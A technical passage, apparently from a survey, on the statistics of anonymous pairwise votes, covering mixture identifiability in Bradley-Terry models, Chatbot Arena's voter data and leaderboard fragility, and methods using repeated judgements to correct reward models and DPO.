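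"Almost always" means that the exceptions form a set of zero volume among all possible scores and shares. Zhang and colleagues describe one exception, which they credit to earlier work by Oh and Shah and by Chierichetti and colleagues. Half the population likes both item 1 and item 2, the other half dislikes both just as strongly, and everyone is neutral about the rest. The votes on every pair then split evenly. They would also split evenly if half the population liked item 1 and disliked item 2, and the other half did the opposite. Adding more neutral items would not distinguish the two cases.

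In that example, the average scores are the same in both populations, so the analyst could still rank the items by average. In some other exceptions, the averages differ. Suppose two equally common types disagree only about item 1 and are neutral about all the others. If item 1 gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, its average lead could be 0.41 or 3.91, as in the earlier table, however many items there are.

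Zhang and colleagues think analysts can reasonably assume that such cases don't arise in practice. Exact ties between many items are indeed unlikely, but near-ties are common, and a small error in the vote shares can then cause a large error in the estimated types.

### How far the theorem helps in practice

A more serious restriction is that Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem only for two types. With three types, five items give 10 equations for 14 unknowns, and counting equations and unknowns shows that at least seven items are needed. If the number of types can grow with the number of items, adding items never solves this problem.

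An example adapted from Shirali and colleagues' third proof shows this. The population consists of as many equal-sized groups as there are items, and each group has a view about only one item and is neutral about the rest. In each group, that item wins two thirds of the votes against any other. Every pair then splits evenly across the population, because the two groups with a view about either item cancel out and the others choose at random. But the group with a view about item A could consist of two halves, one choosing A 97% of the time and the other 37%. A would still win two thirds of that group's votes, but with three items its average score would rise from 0.23 to 0.47. A would then have the highest average score even though the votes are tied. The same construction works with larger numbers of items, such as five or fifty.

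The theorem also assumes that the analyst knows every vote share exactly, so it doesn't establish how many votes would be enough. A simple case suggests that the number can be very large. Shirali and colleagues show that a mixture of two equally common types, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, doesn't fit a single Bradley-Terry model. The misfit is tiny. The log-odds gap between the lowest and highest items is 2.424 when the two smaller gaps are added, and 2.398 when the items are compared directly. It would take about 150,000 votes on each of the three pairs for this difference to be twice its standard error. Those votes would only suggest that one set of scores isn't enough, and wouldn't identify the types.

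Strong disagreement is much easier to notice. In the earlier example of seventy people against thirty, every pair splits 70 to 30, and about 80 votes per pair would show that no single set of scores fits. The analyst still wouldn't know why the model failed. Fang and colleagues describe mixtures of Bradley-Terry models as notoriously difficult to analyse. Methods that sort people into types usually rely on more than anonymous votes. For instance, *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) groups users by how often each of them preferred each item, which requires linking each user's judgements.

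Finally, a mixture that fits perfectly doesn't explain who the types are. If the second type's scores are the exact opposite of the first type's, the mixture formula becomes

P(a vote goes to i over j) = w × p + (1 − w)(1 − p),

which is Crowd-BT's pooled formula with m = w. If w is 0.8, the other 20% may sincerely prefer the opposite order or may have misread the question, as in the example of seventy people against thirty. Anonymous votes add a third possibility, which is that everyone has the same taste but reports the wrong choice one time in five. If the minority is sincere, the average gap between two items is only 0.6 times the gap that the majority perceives, because the minority's scores partly cancel it. Under the other two explanations, everyone perceives the full gap. Anonymous votes can determine the 0.8, but not which of these explanations is right.

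## Anonymous votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, ranks language models by public vote. Several of its public datasets don't show which votes came from the same person, so the limits described in the previous section apply to any analysis of them. The platform's operators can see the network address behind each vote, and they have sometimes published labels derived from those addresses. Outsiders can therefore look for careless voters, or for changes in voters' standards, only in some releases.

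### How Arena collects votes

Visitors to Arena must first accept terms that allow the platform to publish their data, according to Chiang and colleagues. After reading the two unnamed models' answers, they can continue the conversation before voting for either model, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

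The crowd is large, but most visitors vote only a few times. In its first three months, the site collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses, or 2.8 per address (Arena, 2024). *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) puts the total at just over 2 million votes by October 2024. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a log of 1.8 million votes with 492,000 different voter labels, or under four votes per label. Activity was very uneven, though, and the most active 1% of labels in the paper's main sample accounted for 22% of the votes.

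In 2024, the platform used bot checks from Cloudflare and Google, limited the number of votes from each IP address per day, and removed extra copies of the most common prompts, according to Zhao and colleagues. By September 2026, Arena was telling visitors that they could vote as often as they liked. Arena may have removed the daily limit, or the limit may be too high for ordinary visitors to notice.

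Chiang and colleagues' test for unusual voters gives each of a visitor's votes a p-value by comparing it with past votes on the same two models. If 10% of past voters preferred model B to model A, a vote for B gets a p-value of about 0.1 and a vote for A gets about 1. The test adds up −2 log p over the visitor's votes, checks the total at five random points, and flags the visitor if the total is larger than chance would explain.

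Chiang and colleagues tried this on 25 anomalous visitors, who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts, and 25 ordinary visitors with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 14 visitors, 13 of whom were anomalous, so it found 52% of the anomalous visitors. The researchers report a true positive rate of 90%, but this seems to be the share of flagged visitors who were anomalous.

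The test can't detect people who vote at random on closely matched models, because the crowd's votes on those models also split evenly. On such a pair, each vote adds at most 1.39 to the total, while the threshold rises by about 2 per vote. These pairs are common on Arena, which deliberately shows closely matched models more often to settle their order. On less even pairs, the test could flag a careful visitor with unusual taste.

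### Which releases identify voters

In July 2023, LMSYS, the site's founding group, published 33,000 conversations with a label for each voter, which am-ELO needed. A later release of about 57,000 conversations seems to have had no voter labels. Zhao and colleagues describe each of its records as a prompt, two answers, the names of the two models and the vote.

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used a release of about 140,000 conversations from 2025. They state that "the identity of the voter is not provided", so they treated every vote as coming from a separate user, although one person may have cast several. The August 2024 log that Chen, Zheng and Zhu used contains no prompts or answers, but it has a hashed identifier for each voter, a scrambled code derived from the IP address.

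| Release | Votes | Prompts and answers | Voter label |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 conversations | 33,000 | Yes | Yes |
| "55k" conversations | 57,477 | Yes | None described |
| August 2024 log | 1.8 million | No | Yes, hashed |
| 2025 "140k" conversations | 135,634 | Yes | No |

Moondra and colleagues give no reason for the missing voter label. Arena says in general that it removes identifying details from shared data so that nobody can link the data to a particular visitor. Privacy is a plausible reason for leaving voter labels out of a release that includes prompts. If one person mentions an employer in one conversation and an illness in another, a label connecting the two could reveal who they are, even without a name. LMSYS (2023) tried to remove every conversation containing personal information from the 2023 release, but someone could still have combined harmless details from several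 conversations.

The privacy argument is weaker for a log without text, as the August 2024 release shows. But two of Arena's promises to share data don't mention voter labels. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) promised to share 20% of the votes from time to time, with prompts, answers and model names. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena went further and promised, from July 2025, to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. Reproducing the leaderboard requires only the models' names and the votes. By September 2025, LMArena (2025) was describing its releases as a fraction of the data it collected.

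Disagreement is hard to interpret without voter labels. Moondra and colleagues report that 72% of the decisive votes in the 2025 release cancel out against opposite votes on the same two models. They attribute this to groups with conflicting preferences, especially speakers of different languages. But 72% would also cancel if all voters belonged to one population and the stronger model in each pair won 64% of the votes. Labels would have let the researchers check whether the same people kept voting against the majority.

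They do have separate evidence that language matters. Rankings they fitted to votes in a single language had a much wider spread of scores than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. As with the earlier LMArena results by language, this doesn't show whether voters' tastes or the quality of models' writing differed.

### Careless votes and equal answers

Zhao and colleagues distinguish between apathetic and arbitrary votes. Apathetic votes come from people who don't care which answer is better, while arbitrary votes come from people who try to judge but have no clear basis for choosing. If the two answers are equally good, a careful voter may pick either one, just as a careless voter would, so their votes look the same in the record.

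The totals can also look the same. Suppose careful voters prefer model A's answer 70% of the time when the answers differ in quality. If 40% of the votes are careless, A's share falls to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. If nobody is careless but 40% of the prompts produce equally good answers, A's share is also 62%.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found over 1,000 prompts in the 2025 release that consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". Many of the answers were almost the same, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time instead of choosing a tie. The researchers suggest these choices were arbitrary. Some voters may have been testing the site, while others may have slightly preferred one greeting.

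Voter labels would help identify careless voters, whose votes split evenly even on prompts where other people agree. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings implied by each voter's votes, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about models overall. But with fewer than four votes per label on average, this could work only for the most active voters.

Filtering by agreement on single answers is riskier. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification, but their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, still ranged only from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 means chance agreement. A filter that removed people who disagreed with the others would have removed careful annotators.

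### Replacing votes with random ones

Zhao and colleagues also ran an early simulation of how much careless votes could affect the leaderboard. They treated the 55k release as correct, replaced some of its votes with random ones, and tracked the ranks of three of its 64 models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
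| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved five places, one up and one down. Chance probably explains much of this movement, although random votes can reverse a ranking systematically when models face different opponents, as the previous section showed. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes and rose five with 10%, which doesn't look like a steady effect. The table also lists only one rank for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between random draws.

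The models in the middle of the ranking must also have been close together. Each model in this release appears in about 1,800 votes on average. Replacing a tenth of those votes with coin tosses would typically shift a model's score by about 4 Elo points through chance alone. If that was enough to move a model five places, several models were only a few points apart, and their order was uncertain before anyone added random votes.

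Zhao and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many voters are apathetic. An earlier check by Chiang and colleagues gives a very rough idea. Two graduate students judged 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, without seeing which model wrote which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine.

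| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Voters' agreement with each expert | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% |

Suppose every voter either judged like an expert or voted at random, and a random vote agrees with an expert half the time. Random votes would then make up about 36% of the votes in the first row and 3% in the second. The two estimates are far apart, and 160 battles are too few to make either precise. They also count a mistaken vote as random when the voter read both answers but missed a factual error, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between voters and experts to such mistakes.

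### Removing two votes

Leaderboards can also change when an analyst removes a few genuine votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Trying every possible pair of votes among 57,477 would mean refitting the Bradley-Terry model about 1.65 billion times, so they used an approximation:

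1. Fit the model to all the votes and note the gap between the first two models.
2. Use a linear approximation to estimate how much the gap would change without each vote.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Refit the model exactly and check whether the order has changed.

Because of the last step, every reversal they report is real, although the method may miss others.

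On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Surprising losses affect a model's score most because a Bradley-Terry fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins. Suppose a model had a 95% chance of winning a comparison that it lost. Removing that vote lowers its expected wins by 0.95 but doesn't change its actual wins, so its score has to rise until the two match again. Removing a loss to an equally strong opponent lowers its expected wins by only 0.5.

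A language model that reviewed the two votes rated them atypical of what most users would prefer. The votes may have been careless, or the weaker models may have given better answers those times. Results for other data show that the fragility of the ranking isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

| Data | Source of the results | Results removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
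| Chatbot Arena | Public votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language-model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | Public votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language-model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Matches | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-Bench | Human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

A ranking is fragile whenever the top two are close, even if every voter is careful. In basketball, where results don't depend on voters, 17 results out of almost 110,000 decided which team came first. Similarly, if two models faced the same opponents and one won 3,001 votes and the other 3,000, two votes could reverse their order.

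Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Expert annotators can't be the whole reason, because the MT-Bench ranking was also fairly sturdy when a language model made the judgements. MT-Bench has only six models, so the top two may be further apart. Readers of Arena shouldn't attach much importance to which of two nearly tied models comes first.

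### Whether voters became stricter

Even careful voters may change their standards over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this with the August 2024 log, using only the 1,260,967 votes between models whose versions stay fixed, such as dated releases and models with published weights. If people judge the same two models more harshly in 2024 than in 2023, a change in the models is unlikely to be the reason.

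For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, with a standard error of 0.18. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The choice between the two models was steadier. In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. It had fallen during 2023, but few people voted then.

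The voter labels let the researchers ask whether individual voters had become stricter or stricter people had joined.

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Votes with the same voter label, seen over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Votes with the same voter label on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
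| Each label's first vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

If each label belongs to one person, a change in the mix of voters can't explain the second and third rows. The fourth row shows that newcomers were also stricter from their first vote, perhaps because they had used better chatbots elsewhere or because a different kind of person had started visiting the site. Changes in individual voters and in the mix of voters could therefore both have contributed.

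However, several people may share the address behind a label, or an internet provider may reassign it to someone else. If newer visitors are stricter, the votes under that label can become harsher even though nobody's standards have changed. The log doesn't show how often this happened. The comparison in the third row also uses only 1,292 labels, about 0.3% of those in the sample, and people who return to judge the same two models may not be typical.

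Visitors might also have started asking harder questions, but the rise was still 1.57 points a month after Chen, Zheng and Zhu adjusted for the prompts' language, length and difficulty. It was 1.30 on easy, single-turn English prompts. The log has no text, so they couldn't compare votes on identical prompts. They also couldn't tell whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely for mistakes.

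A change in the share of "both are bad" votes can affect the ratings even if the stronger model wins the same share of decisive votes, those that pick a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when they estimate ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes, roughly as they did in 2024. The gap between the models then shrinks from 83 to 66 Elo points.

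An analyst doesn't need to know who voted to correct for a change that affects all models. For each of 18 frequently judged models, Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The correction requires dates and some models that don't change, and anonymous data can include both.

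### What the safeguards cover

Voters can distort a leaderboard unintentionally, through carelessness or changing standards, and researchers have shown that they can also do so deliberately by casting dishonest votes. Logins, limits on votes per person and tests for unusual voters require the platform to recognise returning visitors. LMArena's policy mentions plans for an optional login, which would identify people more reliably than an IP address, but only those who chose to use it. Most of LMArena's other safeguards don't depend on identity.

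| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Needs identity |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden model names | Bias towards well-known companies | No |
| Random pairing | Voters choosing which models to judge | No |
| Weighting of pairs | Uneven numbers of votes per pair | No |
| Style control | Bias towards length and formatting | No |
| Confidence intervals and many votes | Random error | No |
| Removal of duplicate prompts | Too much weight on popular test questions | No |
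| Bot checks | Automated votes | No |
| Daily limit per address | Too much influence for one visitor | Yes |
| Test for unusual voters | Votes that often contradict the crowd | Yes |

Random pairing makes it harder for a model's supporters to concentrate their votes on comparisons with a particular rival, which could reverse the order of the two models. But visitors still choose their prompts and decide whether to vote. The models on the site also change over time, so voters in 2023 judged different pairs from voters in 2024.

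Weighting corrects for the platform showing some pairs more often than others. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair, so the scores approximate what equal sampling would give. This reduces the problem in the earlier example with three replies, where the ranking depended on how often the third reply appeared, but it can't correct for missing models.

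Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that removing models makes LMArena's rankings less reliable. They found that 205 of 243 public models had effectively left the site, although its official list of retired models had only 47. They also found that the site showed some companies' models much more often than others. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to the leaderboard. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed other parts of the study, including the claim that LMArena had an unstated policy for testing unreleased models.

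Style control extends the Bradley-Terry model with features of the answers. It works with anonymous votes but, like the length corrections described earlier, it can remove real differences in quality.

The confidence intervals account for the limited number of votes, and Chiang and colleagues' method remains valid for the best-fitting scores even if the Bradley-Terry curve is wrong. But it treats votes as independent. If each visitor's votes had a correlation of 0.05 with one another and everyone cast 60 votes, the true standard errors would be about twice as large as the calculated ones. With three or four votes each, they would be only about 6% larger. Arena has many occasional visitors and a few very active ones, so the size of the error depends on how the active ones vote. An analyst with voter labels could account for the correlation by treating each visitor's votes as a group.

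Arena changed its name and some of its rules in 2026, but not its basic method. Jung and colleagues date the name change to late January. Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), sets conditions for scoring models before their public release. Arena marks these scores as preliminary, and the developer must give it access to the model for at least 30 days. If the developer withdraws access sooner, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate the model again. This should reduce the number of models that disappear after a short test, but it doesn't affect how Arena treats voters.

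In September 2026, Arena's FAQ still described a Bradley-Terry model with style control. It listed prompts, votes and model pairs as the data available to researchers and did not mention voter labels. Arena also invited researchers to ask for deeper access, which may be the only way for outsiders to learn which recent votes came from the same visitor.

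## Partial information about annotators

An analyst can recover some of what anonymity hides without having every person's full voting record. Knowing that two judgements came from the same person can be enough to estimate how much people differ, even if the data contain nothing else about that person. (The small worked examples are again original calculations.)

### Asking the same person twice

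The three populations from the earlier example each gave item A 60% of the votes against item B. Suppose each person judges the pair twice, and the two choices are independent given that person's probability of choosing A.

| Population | One person's two choices agree | Two different people agree | Variance of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 52% | 52% | 0 |
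| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 100% | 52% | 0.24 |
| 20% always choose A, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 52% | 0.04 |

Agreement between different people depends only on the overall 60% share, so it is the same in every row. A person who chooses A with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over people, this exceeds the agreement between different people by twice the variance of p.

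Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove an equivalent result without assuming a Bradley-Terry model. They call the variance persistent disagreement because it measures the disagreement that would remain if everyone answered again. They suggest collecting anonymous judgements by default and asking for repeat judgements on a smaller subset. In the example, if about 160 people judged the pair twice, the difference between 52% and 60% would be twice its standard error.

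The estimate is wrong if people remember their first answer. If everyone has a probability of 0.6 but a quarter of people repeat their first answer, agreement rises to 64% and the estimated variance is 0.06 instead of zero. A habit of picking the left-hand item also looks like a firm preference if the layout stays the same. A project can reduce both problems by waiting before the repeat and swapping the items' positions.

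Persistent disagreement isn't necessarily taste, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge, since people can also misread a question consistently.

### From variance to a corrected score

Shirali and colleagues use linked judgements to correct the training of a language model. Each record contains two judgements by one person, which may concern different prompts and replies. The researchers train a joint model, J, on these records to predict the probability that one person makes a given choice in both comparisons.

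They then enter the same pair twice. Let J₁ be the predicted probability that a person chooses A both times, and J₂ the probability that the person chooses A and then B. If the two choices are independent for each person,

J₁ = average of p²

J₂ = average of p(1 − p).

Adding the two gives the average of p, because p² + p(1 − p) = p. The variance of p is the average of p² minus the square of the average, so

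variance of p = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)².

This is the numerator in the paper's Lemma 5.3. J₁ is 0.36, 0.60 and 0.40, and J₂ is 0.24, 0 and 0.20, in the order of the table. J₁ and J₂ sum to 0.6 in each case, and subtracting the square of that sum from J₁ gives variances of 0, 0.24 and 0.04.

The correction requires the variance of people's score gaps, not of their probabilities, so the lemma divides the numerator by the square of the logistic curve's slope at the average gap. This approximation works well when people's gaps are close together. If half the people choose A with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.4, the approximation gives a variance of 0.72, compared with the true value of 0.80. For the earlier population, whose gaps of +3 and −6 are far apart, it gives 4.1 instead of 19.4.

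Disagreement usually pulls vote shares towards 50%, so an ordinary fit underestimates the average gap. Shirali and colleagues replace the ordinary probability with

P(A beats B) ≈ σ(g) + (α/2) σ″(g) V,

where g is the average gap, σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative and V is the estimated variance of the gaps. The number α sets the strength of the correction. Setting it to 0 gives the ordinary model, and the theory recommends 1. In the population with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the ordinary fit gives a gap of 0.41. The correction raises it to 0.49, which matches the true average.

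The researchers built this formula into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairwise judgements without a separate reward model. They tested the correction only in a small artificial setting, with 40 prompts and 40 replies arranged in a circle. One type of person liked replies close to the prompt's position, and two other types liked replies ten places to either side. The replies with the highest average scores were near the two outer positions, but ordinary DPO favoured the middle. With α = 1, corrected DPO favoured the outer positions, and larger values of α brought it closer to the best solution.

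This is encouraging, but the researchers had to know the right answer to see that larger values of α helped, and a real project would have to choose α without knowing it. The joint model's task was also easier than it would be with real text. If nobody judges the same pair twice, the model's predictions for a repeated pair are extrapolations, which are probably more reliable for 40 positions on a circle than for open-ended conversations.

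### What two judgements leave open

Very different populations can have the same average and variance. In the next table, "always" means a gap of 10, so that average gaps can be calculated, and people who toss a coin have a gap of zero.

| Population | Votes for A | One person's two choices agree | Chooses A three times out of three | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half choose A with probability 0.8, half with 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 28.8% | 0.49 |
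| 20% always choose A, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 60% | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| 90% choose A with probability 2/3, 10% always choose B | 60% | 60% | 26.7% | −0.38 |

The first row describes mild differences of taste, while the second may describe a crowd of mostly spammers. Collecting two judgements of this pair from each person isn't enough to distinguish them, however many people take part. In the last row, even the order of the average scores is different, because a small minority strongly prefers B. Any correction that uses only the average and variance would give the same answer for all three populations, so it would be wrong for at least two of them.

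A third judgement from each person would separate these populations. Using the full pattern of answers, about 380 people would be enough to distinguish the first row from the second at twice the standard error. But other populations would match on three judgements and differ on the fourth. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that with t observations per person, an analyst can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ, and from these recover the distribution of p with an error proportional to 1/t. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) proves that when there are many more people than observations per person, maximum likelihood reaches this rate and no method can improve on it.

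Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many judgements from each person, and recruiting more people is no substitute. Few people would judge one pair ten times, and those who did would probably remember their answers. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar conclusion about two-way comparisons. Even with infinitely many users, a finite number of comparisons from each doesn't identify their underlying preferences. Rankings of three or more replies do identify them, even when the rankings are incomplete, so a project might learn more by asking for such rankings than by repeating two-way comparisons.

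Repeats also can't separate careless people from those who consider the items equally good. Saravanan and colleagues show that a "no preference" option identifies the share of people who have no preference but would otherwise have to pick an item. If the 80% in the second row are indifferent, they will choose this option, leaving 20% of answers for A and none for B. If they are spammers who ignore the option, A will still lead by 60 to 40. In practice, a spammer could also click "no preference", and a careful person might use it to avoid a difficult choice. Hui and Berberich's crowd workers also agreed less often when they could call two documents equivalent.

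Saravanan and colleagues combine repeated questions with a "no preference" option to decide how to handle disagreement. If many people have no preference, they recommend asking further questions or making no choice. If persistent disagreement is high, they recommend personalised results. If both are low, they treat the disagreement as noise. In simulations where all three cases produced matching anonymous votes, only the combination reliably identified each case. The researchers generated the data from their own model, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but don't show that real annotators behave this way.

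### When every type judges every pair

With much more information, an analyst can estimate the average gap exactly. Suppose that there are m equally common types of people, each following a Bradley-Terry model, and that one person of each type judges every pair. Let type u's gap in favour of A be g_u. The odds that this person chooses A are e^(g_u), and multiplying the odds for all types gives

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = e^(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_m).

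The logarithm of this ratio is m times the average gap, however much the types disagree. If two types choose A with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, both choose A 32% of the time and both choose B 12% of the time. The ratio is 8 to 3, and half its logarithm is 0.49, which is the true average gap. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a training rule that uses only unanimous comparisons.

Unlike the ratio of unanimous votes, the ratio between the two kinds of split vote can differ when the average gap is the same. In the same example, the first type chooses A and the second chooses B 48% of the time, while the reverse happens 8% of the time. If both types instead had a gap of 0.49, unanimous votes would still favour A by 8 to 3, but the two kinds of split would be equally common. A rule that moved the average gap up or down after a particular split would therefore give different results for the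 two populations.

Rules of this form depend on the replies only through the probabilities that the language model and its starting version give them. The researchers prove that with four or more types, no such rule can use split votes and still be sure of finding the right average as the data grow. Discarding split votes leaves little data when people disagree. If each type is equally likely to choose either item, three types are unanimous on 25% of pairs and ten types on only 0.2%.

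The earlier reward-model result, with three simulated annotator types who preferred different lengths of text, comes from a larger test of this rule. Shirali and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model, and 160,800 pairs of chatbot replies. In the anonymous condition, one randomly chosen type labelled each pair, while in the other, all three types judged each pair repeatedly until they agreed. They also trained a language model directly on each set of labels. The table shows how often each trained model agreed with the true average score on test pairs, averaged over five runs.

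| Trained model | Anonymous labels | Labels from all types |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Language model trained directly | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Labels from all types gave better results in every run, but the comparison favours them. The researchers repeated the judgements until the types agreed, which kept all 160,800 pairs, so the test doesn't show what is lost by discarding disagreements. The repetition also required far more judgements. If every type were equally likely to choose either reply, agreement would take 12 judgements per pair on average, compared with one in the anonymous condition.

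The unanimous labels are also less noisy. When three types with an average gap of 0.5 agree, they choose the better reply 82% of the time, whereas one person with that gap chooses it 62% of the time. Some of the 4.3-percentage-point gain may therefore come from cleaner labels. The result isn't direct evidence about the variance correction, which needs much less information and which the researchers didn't try on Llama-3-8B.

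They suggest using the same labels more efficiently by training a separate reward model for each annotator type, averaging the scores, and relabelling the data with the averages. This keeps the split votes and still aims at the right average. However, it requires knowing each annotator's type and having enough judgements to train every model.

### What other information can identify

Few projects can ask every type of person about every pair. The cheaper kinds of information in the table below answer different questions.

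| Information | What it can identify | Main cost | What it reveals about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of one pair by one person | Variance of preferences on that pair | Twice as many judgements | Two choices by one unnamed person |
| "No preference" option | Share of people who decline to choose | Fewer clear choices | Very little |
| Group attributes | Each group's vote share | Extra questions and enough judgements per group | Group membership, which may identify someone in combination |
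| Gold pairs without annotator labels | Average reliability | Expert verdicts and extra judgements | Very little |
| Several annotators per item, without labels | Vote share on each item | Fewer items for the same budget | Very little |
| Session labels | Links between choices in one visit | Little, if the site already tracks visits | A short series of choices, and perhaps prompts |
| Pseudonyms | Individual reliability and taste, given enough judgements | Secure storage of long records | A long history of choices, and perhaps prompts |

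Group attributes give a lower limit on how much people differ. If half the voters belong to a group that chooses A 80% of the time and the other half to a group that chooses it 40% of the time, the variance of p, a voter's probability of choosing A, is at least 0.04. If both groups choose A 60% of the time, the lower limit is zero, but every voter may still have a firm preference.

A single attribute of an annotator can be useful without revealing much. To find the opposite verdicts in MultiPref, Jha needed to know only whether each judgement came from an expert or a crowd worker. He found a similar rate in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 comparisons on which each group was unanimous. This works only if the groups judge the same items. Jha couldn't use PRISM because only one participant judged each conversation, or HelpSteer2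 because it contains combined scores without annotator identities.

An analyst can estimate the annotators' average reliability without knowing who made each judgement, by taking the share of correct choices on gold pairs, which have an obvious answer. This estimate could supply the number missing from the earlier chain of four items, but even an error of 0.01 gave the wrong order in that example. Getting within 0.01 at two standard errors would take 6,400 gold judgements. The method also assumes that the same mix of people judges the gold pairs and the other pairs with the same care. Questions of taste may have no correct answers.

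Collecting several judgements per item without recording which ones came from the same annotator doesn't help separate the three original populations, since two different annotators agree 52% of the time in all three. It does measure each item's vote share more precisely. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this precision is more useful than extra prompts when training language-model judges to predict vote shares. It used 50,000 labels either on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each or on 50,000 prompts with one each.

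The single labels gave better predictions with the researchers' best training method. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error was 0.076, compared with 0.097 for the repeated labels. However, the two datasets used different training methods, and with another method the single labels did slightly worse on a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The labels came from a language model playing random personas, so the best split of a budget may differ for human annotators.

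Some methods need a label for each user but not the text of their conversations. Chatbot companies sometimes show users two replies to their own question and ask which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that gold pairs and repeats don't suit this setting, because the company can't choose users' questions or make them answer again. They propose generating the two replies with different language models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's reply more often, while a careless one should choose each about equally. Their model is

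P(user j chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η_j (μ − 1/2),

where μ is the stronger model's true win rate and η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for a coin-tosser to 1 for a fully attentive user. It has the same form as BBQ, with one average win rate in place of a separate probability for each pair.

Choices alone don't show how attentive a user is. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, μ may be 0.6 and the user fully attentive, or μ may be 1 and the user's attentiveness only 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of expert judgements. With 50 judgements and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.07. An estimate one standard error too high, 0.67, would make a fully attentive user appear to have an attentiveness of 0.59. This error matters when applying a fixed cut-off for attentiveness, but any estimate of μ above one half gives the same ranking of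 users.

Long records matter more, because at μ = 0.6 it takes about 100 judgements to separate a fully attentive user from a coin-tosser by two standard errors. The basic version also assumes that the stronger model has the same win rate for every user. Someone whose questions are easy for both models, or who prefers the weaker model's style, would look careless.

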